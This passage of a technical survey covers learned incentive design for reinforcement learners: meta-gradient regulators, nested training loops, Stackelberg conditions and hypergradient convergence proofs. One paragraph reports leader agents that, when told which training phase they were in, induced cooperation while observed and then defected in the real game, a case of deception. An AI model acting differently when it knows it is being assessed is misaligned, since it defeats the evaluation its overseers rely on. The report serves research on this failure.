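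In MetaGrad, Yang and colleagues moved LIO's method to a central regulator. The learners are ordinary reinforcement learners that can't give one another incentives, and a neural network sets an incentive between 0 and 2 for each type of action. MetaGrad differentiates through one learner update at a time. To save computation, it uses each new episode twice, first to measure the effect of the last update and then as training data for the next one.

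In one version of Escape Room, two of the five players must pull the lever. The other three can then earn 10 each, while the lever-pullers lose 1 each, so each needs a payment of slightly more than 1 to make pulling worthwhile. If the payments count only as a cost, the best total score is about $30-2-2=26$. With ten players and five lever-pullers, it is about $50-5-5=40$. MetaGrad reached both scores. In a two-player version, it learned to pay the lever-puller just over 1 and the other player nothing.

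The comparison with joint training, in which the regulator is another standard reinforcement learner, is closer to a test of the zero-gradient argument. Yang and colleagues tried joint training with several sets of possible payments and with continuous payments, and tuned all the methods with the same procedure. Joint training succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the random seed from the tuning search. They explain that such a regulator improves only by luck, because the right payment gets credit only if it changes the learners' behaviour and the regulator then chooses it again in a later episode in which the change is beneficial.

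Joint training is especially difficult in Escape Room because payments below 1 don't make pulling the lever worthwhile, so the regulator may have no good outcomes to learn from. Yang and colleagues think MetaGrad's advantage was smaller in their tax experiments because the learners there earn something at any tax rate.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Yang and colleagues used a small map with two learners. The regulator saw the whole map and could reward firing the cleaning beam, collecting apples or anything else. Under MetaGrad, one learner cleaned while the other collected apples, and welfare was high. Under joint training, both cleaned occasionally but rushed to collect any apples that appeared, and welfare stayed low. These results come from ten runs and show that MetaGrad also works when the learners have to interpret images, though the experiment had only two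 learners.

An earlier LIO experiment in Cleanup shows how an incentive function can get worse after it has succeeded. At several points in training, Yang and colleagues measured the rewards that an apple-collecting agent gave scripted partners. At first it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it was also rewarding misses. They suggest that its real partner had become so reliable that the agent forgot the difference between cleaning and missing. This is another case of settled learners giving a weak signal, since once a partner stops making a mistake, play no longer provides evidence about whether to reward that mistake. They conclude that learners need to keep exploring for the incentives to stay correct.

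### What the method needs to know

MetaGrad has direct access to the learners' policy parameters and gradients, but in its intended setting, separate parties train the agents and may not want to share this information. Yang and colleagues suggest fitting a model to each learner's observed actions and differentiating through that model instead. A version of LIO that did this solved Escape Room with two and three players, though more slowly. It still needed to know the other agents' observations and rewards, and that they learned by policy gradients.

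The learners' rewards must also be differentiable in the incentives. Payments, tolls and tax brackets meet this requirement, but a rule that permits or forbids something has to be replaced with a smoother version, such as a probability of enforcing it. The regulator also differentiates through the learners' gradient updates, which introduces second derivatives and can make the computation awkward. In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues left a memory layer out of the learners' policies to avoid complications with these derivatives.

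A regulator that differentiates through only one of the learners' updates can undervalue incentives that take longer to work. Suppose two workers can earn 10 for the group if both join a project, and joining costs each of them 1. If they join independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, welfare is $10pq - p - q$, excluding the regulator's payments. Raising $p$ increases welfare only if $q$ is above 10%. Now suppose the regulator already pays enough to make joining worthwhile, but each worker still joins only 5% of the time. The next update will make each worker slightly more likely to join, usually alone, which lowers welfare, so a regulator following the one-step gradient will cut the payment. If it had kept the payment, both workers would eventually have joined every time and welfare would have reached 8.

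Yang and colleagues defend looking only a short way ahead. They argue that the regulator needs good incentives at the end of training, and that the learners' eventual best response to each temporary incentive may not give the most useful direction for the next change. That is a fair point about speed, but it doesn't help the workers in the example. The LIO paper lists longer-term effects as an open problem and suggests differentiating through a series of updates. The opposite extreme is to differentiate through the learners' fully adapted behaviour, but Wei and colleagues warn that this involves inverting a large matrix of second derivatives, which is often impractical.

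*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests an intermediate approach on learners that share a limit, such as three buildings on one electricity grid. A common penalty discourages them from exceeding the limit, and a method called LiRA learns what share of the penalty each learner should bear. LiRA saves the learners' current state, runs several trial continuations of $k$ updates each, estimates how the shares affect welfare at the end, and discards the trials. The real learners then continue under the revised shares.

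Looking through two or more updates adds a term to the gradient. The learners collect their first batch of experience before the new shares can affect them. By the second batch, they have already changed, so the shares influence the data as well as the update the learners make from it. Cao and colleagues' gradient accounts for both:

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(\theta_k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{dW(\theta_k)}{d\phi}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[W(\theta_k)\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\frac{d\ln P(D_t)}{d\phi}\right].$$

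$P(D_t)$ is the probability of collecting batch $D_t$ under the learners' policies at that point. The left term of the sum comes from applying the chain rule through the updates with the data held fixed, and the right term is a correction that accounts for changes in the data.

In four tasks with between 3 and 400 learners, LiRA achieved higher average welfare than splitting the penalty equally or adjusting each learner's penalty separately. The gain over equal shares ranged from less than 1% in an inventory task to 29% in a driving task, where results varied widely across six runs. In the building task, two of the three buildings tended to be too cold. In the run that Cao and colleagues examined closely, LiRA gave those two about 39% of the penalty each and the third 22%. The cold buildings cut their cooling, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable.

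Longer look-aheads did worse, however. In the building task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, looking two updates ahead scored −14,500, three scored −18,100 and four scored −19,000, while equal shares scored −16,900. Cao and colleagues ran each condition only three times, the results varied widely, and the other settings stayed at the values used for two updates, so a longer look-ahead might do better with more trials or different step sizes. They also didn't test a one-update look-ahead or compare LiRA with a jointly trained regulator. The experiment supports learning incentives through the learners' updates, but it doesn't show that looking further ahead corrects short-sightedness.

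### Doing without the learners' gradients

*Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method that needs no model of the learners. The regulator works out how welfare would change if each learner did slightly more of an activity, then raises that learner's payment for the activity if welfare would rise and lowers it if welfare would fall. This works as long as the learners, taken together, respond to higher payments by doing more of what the regulator pays for. The regulator doesn't need to know how strongly each one responds.

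In the data sharing game, this rule would keep raising a payment for cooperation at the same speed whether the learners cooperated 50% or 2% of the time. To prove that the method converges, Vasileiou and colleagues assume that actions vary continuously, that each set of payments leads to one stable equilibrium, and that the best outcome lies somewhere between the extremes. The game breaks these conditions. Its best outcome is full cooperation, so the payment would keep growing. The regulator must also know how welfare depends on the learners' actions, which it often doesn't in a long game with an unknown environment.

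Black-box search needs neither that knowledge nor access to the learners. It picks an incentive scheme, lets the learners train under it and scores the result. Evolution strategies do this for many random variations of the regulator's parameters and move towards those that scored well. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the incentives and uses it to choose the most promising scheme to try next. Both get around the zero-gradient problem because they score a scheme after the learners have adapted to it. With long enough training runs, they also avoid the short-sightedness of a one-step gradient.

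Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, used Bayesian optimisation to set tolls on a road network modelled on part of London, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. They chose it because each score requires a compute-intensive training run and gradient methods would need many scores. After 150 rounds of search, the method had found three roads to toll, and the tolls reduced congestion and clearly improved total welfare. In another experiment, the method set incentives for 2,000 simulated agents choosing where to locate. The paper's theoretical guarantees cover only potential games, in which a single function tracks what any player gains by changing its own policy.

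The procedure also restarts the learners for each new incentive scheme, so no scheme has to change the behavior of learners that have already settled on defection, where the regulator's gradient nearly disappears. A government can't reset its taxpayers' habits this way, and a scheme that works on fresh learners may work much more slowly on a population with established habits.

The main drawback of Bayesian optimisation is the amount of training it needs. In the road experiment, the learners trained for 6,000 iterations under each set of tolls, so 150 full runs would take 900,000 iterations. Bayesian optimisation also works best with few parameters, so Mguni and colleagues described each toll with a short formula, while MetaGrad could train a neural network.

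LIO's experiments compare the two approaches on a small scale, in a two-player Escape Room where only one player can give incentives. One version of that player kept its incentive policy fixed while the recipient trained over many episodes, and learned only from a test score at the end. This version improved the total reward, but much more slowly than LIO. Yang and colleagues also had to pair it with a simpler, faster-learning recipient, because otherwise each training run would have taken too long.

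## How long the learners should train between policy changes

A regulator that waits for its learners to adapt gets a more accurate score for each policy, but it can try fewer policies. The number of learner updates per policy change, $K$ in the nested loops, sets this trade-off. MetaGrad uses one update, the data sharing game uses 50, and some systems wait until the learners stop changing. In joint training, the regulator and the learners update together after each batch of play, so the regulator scores a policy before the learners have adapted to it.

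The data sharing game shows how much the choice matters. Suppose one-parameter learners with a step size of 0.1 start by cooperating half the time, and the regulator holds the tax fixed while they train. Ignoring sampling noise, average welfare afterwards would be:

| Learner updates | Policy changes in 1,000 rounds | Welfare with no tax | Welfare with a 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.98 | 3.01 |
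| 50 | 20 | 1.98 | 3.59 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.09 | 4.80 |
| Fully adapted | – | 1.00 | 5.00 |

If the learners update only once between policy changes, a good tax and no tax look almost the same. After 500 updates, nearly the full difference is visible, but the regulator has time to try only two policies.

If the regulator can only compare scores, a longer inner loop can save samples. After one learner update, the regulator needs about 70,000 trials of each rate to tell a 25% tax from a 35% tax. After 50 updates, the difference in welfare grows from 0.0075 to about 0.37, and about 30 trials of each rate are enough. Each trial is longer, but the total falls from more than 70,000 rounds per tax rate to about 1,500. At first, the difference grows in proportion to the number of updates, $K$, while the number of trials needed falls with the square of the difference. The saving ends once the learners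 have nearly finished adapting.

MetaGrad avoids most of this training by differentiating through the learners' update. Yang and colleagues agree that the regulator should ideally judge incentives by how the learners behave once they have fully adapted, but they think this would take too many samples. Their method needs only one new batch of play per policy change. However, it is short-sighted. In the example of the two workers, paying them to join the project looks harmful until each joins more than 15% of the time.

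Short inner loops can also make a harmful policy look good. Yang and colleagues tested MetaGrad in a simulated economy where workers of different skill gather materials, trade them and build houses. They defined welfare as total income multiplied by a measure of equality. In one run, MetaGrad soon imposed high taxes on the most skilled workers. Equality and measured welfare jumped because the workers hadn't yet learned to earn less. Productivity then collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900, before MetaGrad found taxes that allowed productivity to recover.

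The right number of updates also depends on where the learners start. In the data sharing game, learners who cooperate 2% of the time would need about 1,100 updates under a 50% tax to get back to cooperating half the time. The first 50 updates would raise their cooperation to 2.1%.

### Learning at two speeds

The regulator can use two-timescale learning, changing its policy slowly while the learners adapt quickly, so that it doesn't have to stop and wait for them. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes how this works for a leader and a follower. The follower moves towards its best response between leader updates, and each update is so small that the follower stays close to its best response. The leader can then treat the follower as already adapted.

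A simple model shows how far behind the learners fall. Suppose each policy change moves their best response by a distance $\Delta$, always in the same direction, and each learner update multiplies the remaining distance by $\rho$. After $K$ updates per change, the distance left settles at

$$\frac{\rho^K}{1-\rho^K}\,\Delta.$$

If each update closes 10% of the gap, so that $\rho = 0.9$, the learners end up $9\Delta$ behind with one update per policy change, about $0.5\Delta$ with ten and $0.005\Delta$ with 50. Smaller policy changes reduce $\Delta$ and therefore the lag, so the regulator can use a shorter inner loop.

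*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the leader and follower at different speeds because it is hard to compute the leader's gradient through a deep network's full response. The two speeds can be close. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two language models as leader and follower, and the follower's learning rate is only 2.5 times the leader's.

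A regulator that updates its policy slowly still needs to measure how the learners respond. In the data sharing game, a regulator that treats their behaviour as fixed has a zero gradient, however slow the updates are.

### Relative speed decides who leads

A regulator that updates too quickly can lose its position as leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their data to get a better decision from an algorithm, such as loan applicants trying to raise their credit scores. Learning converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads if it updates its model much more slowly than people adapt, and to the one in which the people lead if it updates much faster.

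Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. A spammer gains little from beating the current filter, because the company will soon retrain it. Spammers do better by choosing emails that will shift the retrained filter in their favour. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares, then logged back on.

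Letting the other side lead can benefit both. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts an outcome from people's features, and people can shift their features to get a higher prediction. Suppose the maximum shift is 2 units and the true weights on the features form a vector of length 1. If the model leads, people shift by the full 2 units, which raises both their average prediction and the model's loss by 0.4. If people lead, they shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the retrained model rely less on those features. Their average prediction then rises by 0.5, and the model's loss rises by only 0.25.

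In simulations where one side updated 100 or 200 times for each update by the other, both sides again did better when the people led by updating slowly, except in settings where the two equilibria coincide. The benefit depends on the game, so this result doesn't mean that a tax regulator should react quickly. It also requires people to learn from what happens after the decision-maker reacts.

Zrnic and colleagues also show that a constant number of updates per policy change can suffice if the learners keep what they have learned after each change. The decision-maker's steps shrink over time, so the learners lag behind by less and less, and the decision-maker's average shortfall goes to zero. If the learners started from scratch each time, the same number of updates would leave an error after every change. The proof assumes that each policy has a single best response and that the learners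 approach it steadily.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes found a case where a regulator can do worse if the learners keep what they learned under earlier policies. They trained a leader and a follower on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. The follower used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each state. When the follower kept its table between policy changes, the pair could settle on the follower's favourite restaurant. Once they had settled on either restaurant, neither player could gain by switching alone. The leader got its own favourite when the follower started each time with a blank table. Restarting the learners takes more samples, but it prevents their earlier learning from keeping the regulator in a worse outcome.

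### Two conditions for a fair score

Gerstgrasser and Parkes ask what a nested system needs in order to find a Stackelberg equilibrium. They treat the followers' adaptation as an oracle, meaning a procedure that takes any leader policy and returns the followers' response. Two conditions are enough:

1. For every policy the leader tries, the followers reach their best response.
2. The leader's score is the reward it earns against that best response.

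If both conditions hold, the policy with the highest score and the response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition. Gerstgrasser and Parkes also show that the conditions are close to necessary for a method that must work in every game, although the score can differ from the leader's reward if the same policies maximize both.

The second condition rules out counting rewards from the period when the followers are still learning. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens if the leader counts them anyway. It changed the battle of the sexes so that the follower earns only 0.001 at the leader's favourite restaurant, compared with 2 at its own, and so learns only slowly to go to the leader's. The follower practised for ten episodes before each real game. When only the real game counted, the leader ended up at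 its favourite in all 25 runs. When practice counted too, it did so in five runs, and in none if it also lost 5 each time the two went to different restaurants.

The conditions define the right score, but reinforcement learning may still fail to maximise it. Theorem 1 of Gerstgrasser and Parkes gives a way to set up the leader's task. It applies when the oracle works only by queries, which means that it presents the leader with a situation and observes the leader's action. Learning by playing against the leader fits this description. Each of the leader's training episodes then has two parts:

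1. **Response.** The followers query the leader or practise against it. The leader acts but earns nothing.
2. **Reward.** The followers stop learning, and the leader plays the game against them for reward.

The theorem shows that the leader's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a single agent sees only part of the current state, and the full state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what comes next. Here, the hidden part includes everything the followers have learned so far. Their learning is part of how the environment changes, so the leader can use standard reinforcement learning. It can also credit its actions in the response part with the reward they bring later.

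Gianluca Brero and colleagues introduced this kind of episode in 2021 as the Stackelberg POMDP, in which the leader observes the followers as they learn by playing the game. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (2022) applied it to a platform whose sellers set prices by Q-learning. Theorem 1 extends the idea to any procedure that works by queries.

The leader must follow the same policy in the response part, when the followers respond to it, and in the real game. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by telling some leaders which part they were in. Those leaders induced cooperation during the response part, then defected in the real game. They earned 0 per round, the maximum, while leaders who weren't told earned −0.8. The extra reward came from deception, since the followers had responded to a policy that the leader didn't follow in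 the real game.

### Why instant responses can mislead the leader

Theorem 2 of Gerstgrasser and Parkes shows that in some games, neither Q-learning nor policy gradients can learn the leader's best policy if training skips the response part. In that setup, the followers' best response is worked out separately, and the leader plays only against fully adapted followers.

Their counterexample is a repeated game with these payoffs (the leader's comes first):

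| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

In any single round, the leader earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever the follower does. Each player remembers only the other's last move. The leader does best by playing tit for tat, because the threat of retaliation makes it worthwhile for the follower to cooperate every time. The leader then earns 0 per round, the most it can get.

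Now suppose the follower plays its best response from the first move. If the leader plays tit for tat, the follower never defects, so the leader never retaliates and learns nothing about retaliation. If the leader follows any other rule for responding to the last move, the follower always defects, and the leader earns −2 in rounds where it forgives and −3 where it retaliates. The leader sees defection only under these other rules, so it learns to forgive and earns −2 in every round. Random exploration doesn't help, because the follower responds to the leader's overall policy and not to occasional random moves.

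The response part fixes this by querying the leader in advance for its action after a defection. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the leader otherwise plays tit for tat. If its response is "defect", the follower cooperates and the leader earns 0 in total, but if its response is "cooperate", the follower defects throughout and the leader earns −20. The leader can now learn that the threat is valuable without ever carrying it out. A regulator has the same problem with a fine that deters everyone, because nobody ever pays it and ordinary play provides no evidence that it works.

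Gerstgrasser and colleagues give an even smaller example. The leader chooses action 1 with probability $p$ and loses 1 each time it does so in the real game. Before the game, the follower sees one sample of the leader's behaviour and copies it. If the follower plays 1, the leader gains 2. The leader therefore earns $2p - p = p$ on average and should always choose 1. But if its gradient includes only its actions in the real game, that gradient is −1. The sample shown to the follower contributes +2, which makes the true gradient +1. In 25 training runs, leaders ended with an average $p$ of 0.989 when the gradient included both parts, and 0.011 when it included only the real game.

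This failure affects methods that assign credit to individual actions. Gerstgrasser and Parkes found that evolution strategies, which score whole policies, still worked with the queries hidden from the leader.

### Well-known systems that break the conditions

Several well-known systems don't meet the two conditions. Gerstgrasser and Parkes list the AI Economist, which doesn't keep training its taxpayers until they stop changing and seems to count welfare earned while they learn. They also list MetaGrad and the Good Shepherd, a 2022 system by Balaguer and colleagues that designs incentives for learners in repeated games and counts rewards throughout their training. The data sharing game also falls short, because its regulator's formula includes welfare from every round, and 50 updates may not be enough for the learners to adapt.

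These systems are therefore not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they may still find good policies. MetaGrad reached the best possible scores in Escape Room with only one learner update per policy change. The conditions guarantee success in every game, but a particular game may be easy enough not to need them.

Counting rewards during learning can also be a deliberate choice. Balaguer and colleagues wanted incentives for people, who need time to adjust, and a policy may be a bad one if it works well only after a long adjustment with low rewards. A government that expects to revise its taxes every few years might reasonably make the same choice.

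Gerstgrasser and colleagues also relax the first condition by letting the followers' response be the result of any fixed learning procedure, even one that stops before reaching a best response. For example, a regulator could train its learners for exactly 50 updates from the same starting point each time and score them only afterwards. The best policy would then be the one that works best for learners with that much training. The data sharing game doesn't quite fit this version either, because its learners carry over what they learned under earlier taxes.

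### Making full adaptation cheaper

Waiting for the learners to finish training before each policy change can take billions of rounds of play. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a platform to keep prices low by choosing which of two sellers' products to display. For each display rule the platform tried, the sellers started from scratch and learned until their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds in a row. Each training run tested 10,000 rules, each at two levels of production cost, so it took at least two billion rounds.

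The researchers saved some computation by having the platform decide once for each pair of prices and reuse that decision. The platform therefore made at most 120 separate decisions per rule, however long the sellers trained. This made the platform's learning problem much shorter, although the sellers still had to play all their rounds.

The learned rules raised consumer surplus, the benefit to buyers after subtracting prices, by 8.4% on average over the best fixed price cap. A simple rule that usually favoured the cheaper seller scored 0.736, above the learned rules' average of 0.697. The best learned rules scored higher, at 0.755, because they guided the sellers' learning more reliably. When production costs were low, the sellers reached the same low price in all 25 tests of one such rule, but in only 20 of 25 tests of the simple rule. That price is also an equilibrium under the simple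 rule, so a regulator that only calculated equilibria would have missed this advantage.

Another approach is to train the followers once for all possible leaders. Gerstgrasser and Parkes do this with a contextual policy, which takes a description of the leader's policy as an extra input. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the description is the leader's answers to three questions: what it does in the first round, what it does after cooperation, and what it does after defection. The follower first learns to respond to different answers by training against many random leaders. They then freeze the follower and train the real leader. At the start of each episode, the leader answers the questions and the follower responds without further training. The questions serve as the response part of the episode, so Theorem 1 still applies.

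On 12 repeated two-player games, this method reached or nearly reached the best possible scores in about 50,000 steps of play, including the follower's training. With a Q-learning follower that started over each time, the leader needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the best score after two million. The Good Shepherd's published scores were similar but came after 1.28 billion steps. It may have reached those scores before its training ended, so the comparison may overstate the difference. To check that the contextual follower was giving its best response, Gerstgrasser and Parkes trained it further against the final leader, and it didn't improve.

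Avoiding retraining matters most when the followers' task is hard to learn. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had two agents play the video game Space Invaders and trade scarce ammunition. Training the contextual follower took about two million steps, and the leader then played roughly 9,500 episodes against it. Retraining a follower for two million steps before every episode would have taken about 19 billion steps. The leaders learned to use their position. The average price of a bullet was 0.66 when the seller led and 0.24 when the buyer led.

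A contextual follower is useful only if it responds correctly to the policies the leader tries. A few questions may not describe a complicated tax system, and a leader could learn to exploit mistakes in the follower's responses. In Space Invaders, the standard network didn't reliably adjust the seller's prices to the buyer's offers, so the researchers had to design a special one. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) trains its follower to imitate expert or rule-based responses to different incentives, then trains the leader against it. This avoids repeated inner loops, but the leader learns to influence the imitation and may do worse with the agents the follower imitates.

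Most regulators also have many learners, who respond to one another as well as to the policy. Gerstgrasser and colleagues designed contextual followers to handle one follower at a time and leave interacting followers to future work. They point to a 2026 method by Thoma, Piliouras and Marris that handles several followers in games where everyone acts once, at the same time. The method trains neural networks in advance to approximate the followers' equilibria, then adjusts the incentives by differentiating through those networks. Doing the same for an economy with many steps remains an open problem.

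## What can be proved about convergence

Most of the regulators described so far look for a good policy by following a gradient. Convergence theorems establish where this search ends and how long it takes. The usual guarantee is that the regulator reaches a stationary point, a policy where the gradient is zero. This may be the best policy, but it may also be a mediocre one that any small change would make worse, or one on a flat stretch where small changes have no effect.

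### Why strong guarantees are rare

In the data sharing game, the learners' best response switches from defection to cooperation when the tax passes 1/3, and welfare jumps from 1 to 5. At a tax of 20%, the slope of welfare with respect to the tax is zero, so a regulator cannot tell from it that 34% would be far better.

At exactly 1/3 the learners are indifferent, and this is where strong and weak Stackelberg equilibria differ. If $S(\phi)$ is the set of the learners' best responses to the regulator's policy $\phi$, the strong version is optimistic about ties and the weak one is pessimistic:

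$$\text{optimistic:}\ \max_\phi \max_{\theta\in S(\phi)} W(\phi,\theta), \qquad \text{pessimistic:}\ \max_\phi \min_{\theta\in S(\phi)} W(\phi,\theta).$$

At a tax of 1/3, an optimistic regulator expects welfare of 5 and a pessimistic one expects 1. If taxing has a small cost that grows with the rate, the optimistic regulator charges exactly 1/3. The pessimistic regulator has no best policy, because it needs a rate above 1/3, and for any such rate there is a slightly lower one, still above 1/3, that costs less.

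Welfare can have many peaks as well as jumps. Gradient ascent reliably finds the maximum of a concave function, which has a single peak, but with many peaks it may stop at a lower one. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, point out that even in the inner problem, a single learner's expected return is not a concave function of its policy, although the standard methods for nested optimisation assume that it is.

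Letchford and colleagues showed in 2012 that finding the leader's best commitment in a stochastic game (another name for a Markov game) is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Most researchers therefore smooth out the jumps and settle for a stationary point.

### Smoothing the step

The usual way to smooth a best response is to pay each learner a small bonus for acting randomly. The bonus is $t$ times the entropy of its policy. For a learner that cooperates with probability $p$, the entropy is

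$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is zero when the learner always does the same thing and largest when $p = 1/2$. In the taxed game, cooperating earns $3x-1$ more than defecting, so the learner's best $p$ satisfies

$$(3x-1) - t\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(3x-1)/t}}.$$

Cooperation now rises smoothly with the tax. Both learners respond in the same way, so welfare is $1+4p^*$, excluding the entropy bonus, which is only a modelling device. With $t = 0.5$, welfare is 1.48 with no tax, 3 at a tax of 1/3 and 3.92 at a tax of 1/2.

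The regulator can find the slope of this curve without solving for $p^*$. Once a learner has finished adapting, its own gradient is zero: $\nabla_\theta J(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)) = 0$. This remains true after a small change in $\phi$, so the direct effect of the change on the learner's gradient and the effect of the learner's adjustment must cancel out:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J + \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J.$$

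This step is an application of the implicit function theorem. The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the learner's return. The hypergradient adds the policy's direct effect on welfare to its effect through the learner:

$$\frac{dW}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial W}{\partial\phi} + \Big(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta W.$$

In the taxed game, the mixed derivative with respect to $p$ and $x$ is 3, and the second derivative with respect to $p$ is $-t/(p(1-p))$. A learner's cooperation therefore changes at a rate of $3p(1-p)/t$. The tax has no direct effect on welfare, and each learner's cooperation raises welfare at a rate of 2, so for two learners

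$$\frac{dW}{dx} = \frac{12\,p(1-p)}{t}.$$

At $t=0.5$ and a tax of 1/3, the slope is 6, so raising the tax by one percentage point adds about 0.06 to welfare. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears once here but twice in the one-step meta-gradient, because slow initial learning doesn't limit a learner that has unlimited time to adapt.

| Entropy weight $t$ | Welfare at no tax | Welfare at 50% tax | Slope at no tax | Slope at 1/3 |
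|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 3.49 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 3.92 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.97 | 0.005 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 5.00 | practically 0 | 300 |

As $t$ shrinks, the curve turns back into a step, with a very steep slope at the threshold and almost none elsewhere, so a regulator that starts with no tax again has almost no slope to follow. A large $t$ keeps the slope but describes learners who choose more randomly. At a 30% tax, the formula with $t=0.5$ predicts welfare of 2.80, while learners who maximise their income would all defect and produce 1. The regulator can therefore rely on the formula only if its learners are about as random as its model assumes.

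Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, studied a leader that follows this total derivative while a follower adapts more quickly. They defined a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium* as a point where the leader's total derivative is zero and the curvature means that small changes would make the leader worse off. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, they proved that every stable resting point is such an equilibrium. A regulator and its taxpayers aren't playing a zero-sum game, and for general games the guarantee is only local. A leader that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium will, with high probability, end up near it.

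### From the formula to an algorithm

Inverting the Hessian takes the most computation in the hypergradient formula, because a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use the formula anyway in *PARL*. Their regulator designs a reward function, mainly to make a robot's behaviour match human preferences. The learner takes $K$ policy-gradient steps, and the regulator then evaluates the hypergradient where the learner has stopped. They proved that the regulator's average squared gradient falls in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ regulator updates. In tests on simulated robots, with a program standing in for the human judges, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

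The proof assumes that the regulator can obtain every derivative exactly and that the learner has one best policy. It also assumes the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which many convergence proofs in this field need in some form. The condition requires a single positive number $\mu$ such that, for every policy,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(J^* - J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J^*$ is the best return the learner can get. In other words, a learner far from its best return must have a steep slope to climb.

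Policy-gradient learners can easily break this condition. In the data sharing game with a 50% tax and no entropy bonus, cooperating earns 0.5 more than defecting. A learner that cooperates 2% of the time falls 0.49 short of its best return, but its squared gradient is only about 0.0001, so $\mu$ can be at most about 0.0002. At 0.2% cooperation, the limit is a hundred times lower. No positive $\mu$ works for every policy, because a learner that has nearly settled on the wrong action has a gradient close to zero. Shen and colleagues note that researchers have established versions of the condition in which $\mu$ varies with the policy, but it isn't clear that a single value exists for bi-level problems.

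### Avoiding the Hessian

Entropy offers a way around the matrix inverse. With an entropy bonus, the learner's best policy has a known form: the log-probability of each action is proportional to that action's long-run value, apart from a constant. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, differentiate this form directly:

$$\frac{d\pi^*(a\mid s)}{dx} = \frac{1}{t}\,\pi^*(a\mid s)\,\partial_x A(s,a).$$

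The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the learner's average action in state $s$. In the taxed game, the advantage of cooperating is $(1-p)(3x-1)$. The formula therefore gives the same answer as before, $3p(1-p)/t$, without computing a Hessian.

The regulator can estimate this quantity by watching the learners act, without knowing how they learned. The main requirement is that they end up close to their best response. Thoma and colleagues proved that the regulator's expected squared gradient then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. This is slower than PARL's rate, but PARL's proof assumes exact derivatives, while theirs allows noisy estimates.

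In one experiment, a learner walked through four rooms to one of two goals, and the regulator placed penalties on the floor to steer it through a particular cell. Noise helped in one setting, where the noisy method scored 0.91 while a method with exact gradients got stuck at 0.58. But the exact method scored higher in five of the nine settings tested.

Thoma and colleagues also found a way to shorten the inner loop for a regulator that controls how the learners train. Suppose $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_K$ are estimates of the hypergradient after longer and longer training runs, each a little more than twice as long as the last. The final estimate equals the first one plus all the successive improvements:

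$$g_K = g_1 + (g_2-g_1) + (g_3-g_2) + \dots + (g_K-g_{K-1}).$$

The regulator picks one improvement at random, computes only that one, and divides it by the probability of having picked it. The average result is still $g_K$. Because the regulator rarely picks the long runs, the expected number of learner updates falls from the order of $K2^K$ to the order of $K^2$. The estimates become noisier, but the added noise grows only in proportion to $K$. A government can't stop its taxpayers' learning at random moments, so this method is for simulations.

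The known form of the best policy is exact only if the learner's network can represent that policy. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) extends the approach to networks that can't. The method replaces the hard-to-compute derivatives with the long-run sum of changes in reward, which the regulator can learn the same way a learner estimates its long-run reward. This introduces an error that grows with the mismatch between the network and the ideal policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to bring the squared gradient down to $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for a 2025 method by Gaur and colleagues.

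### Turning the constraint into a penalty

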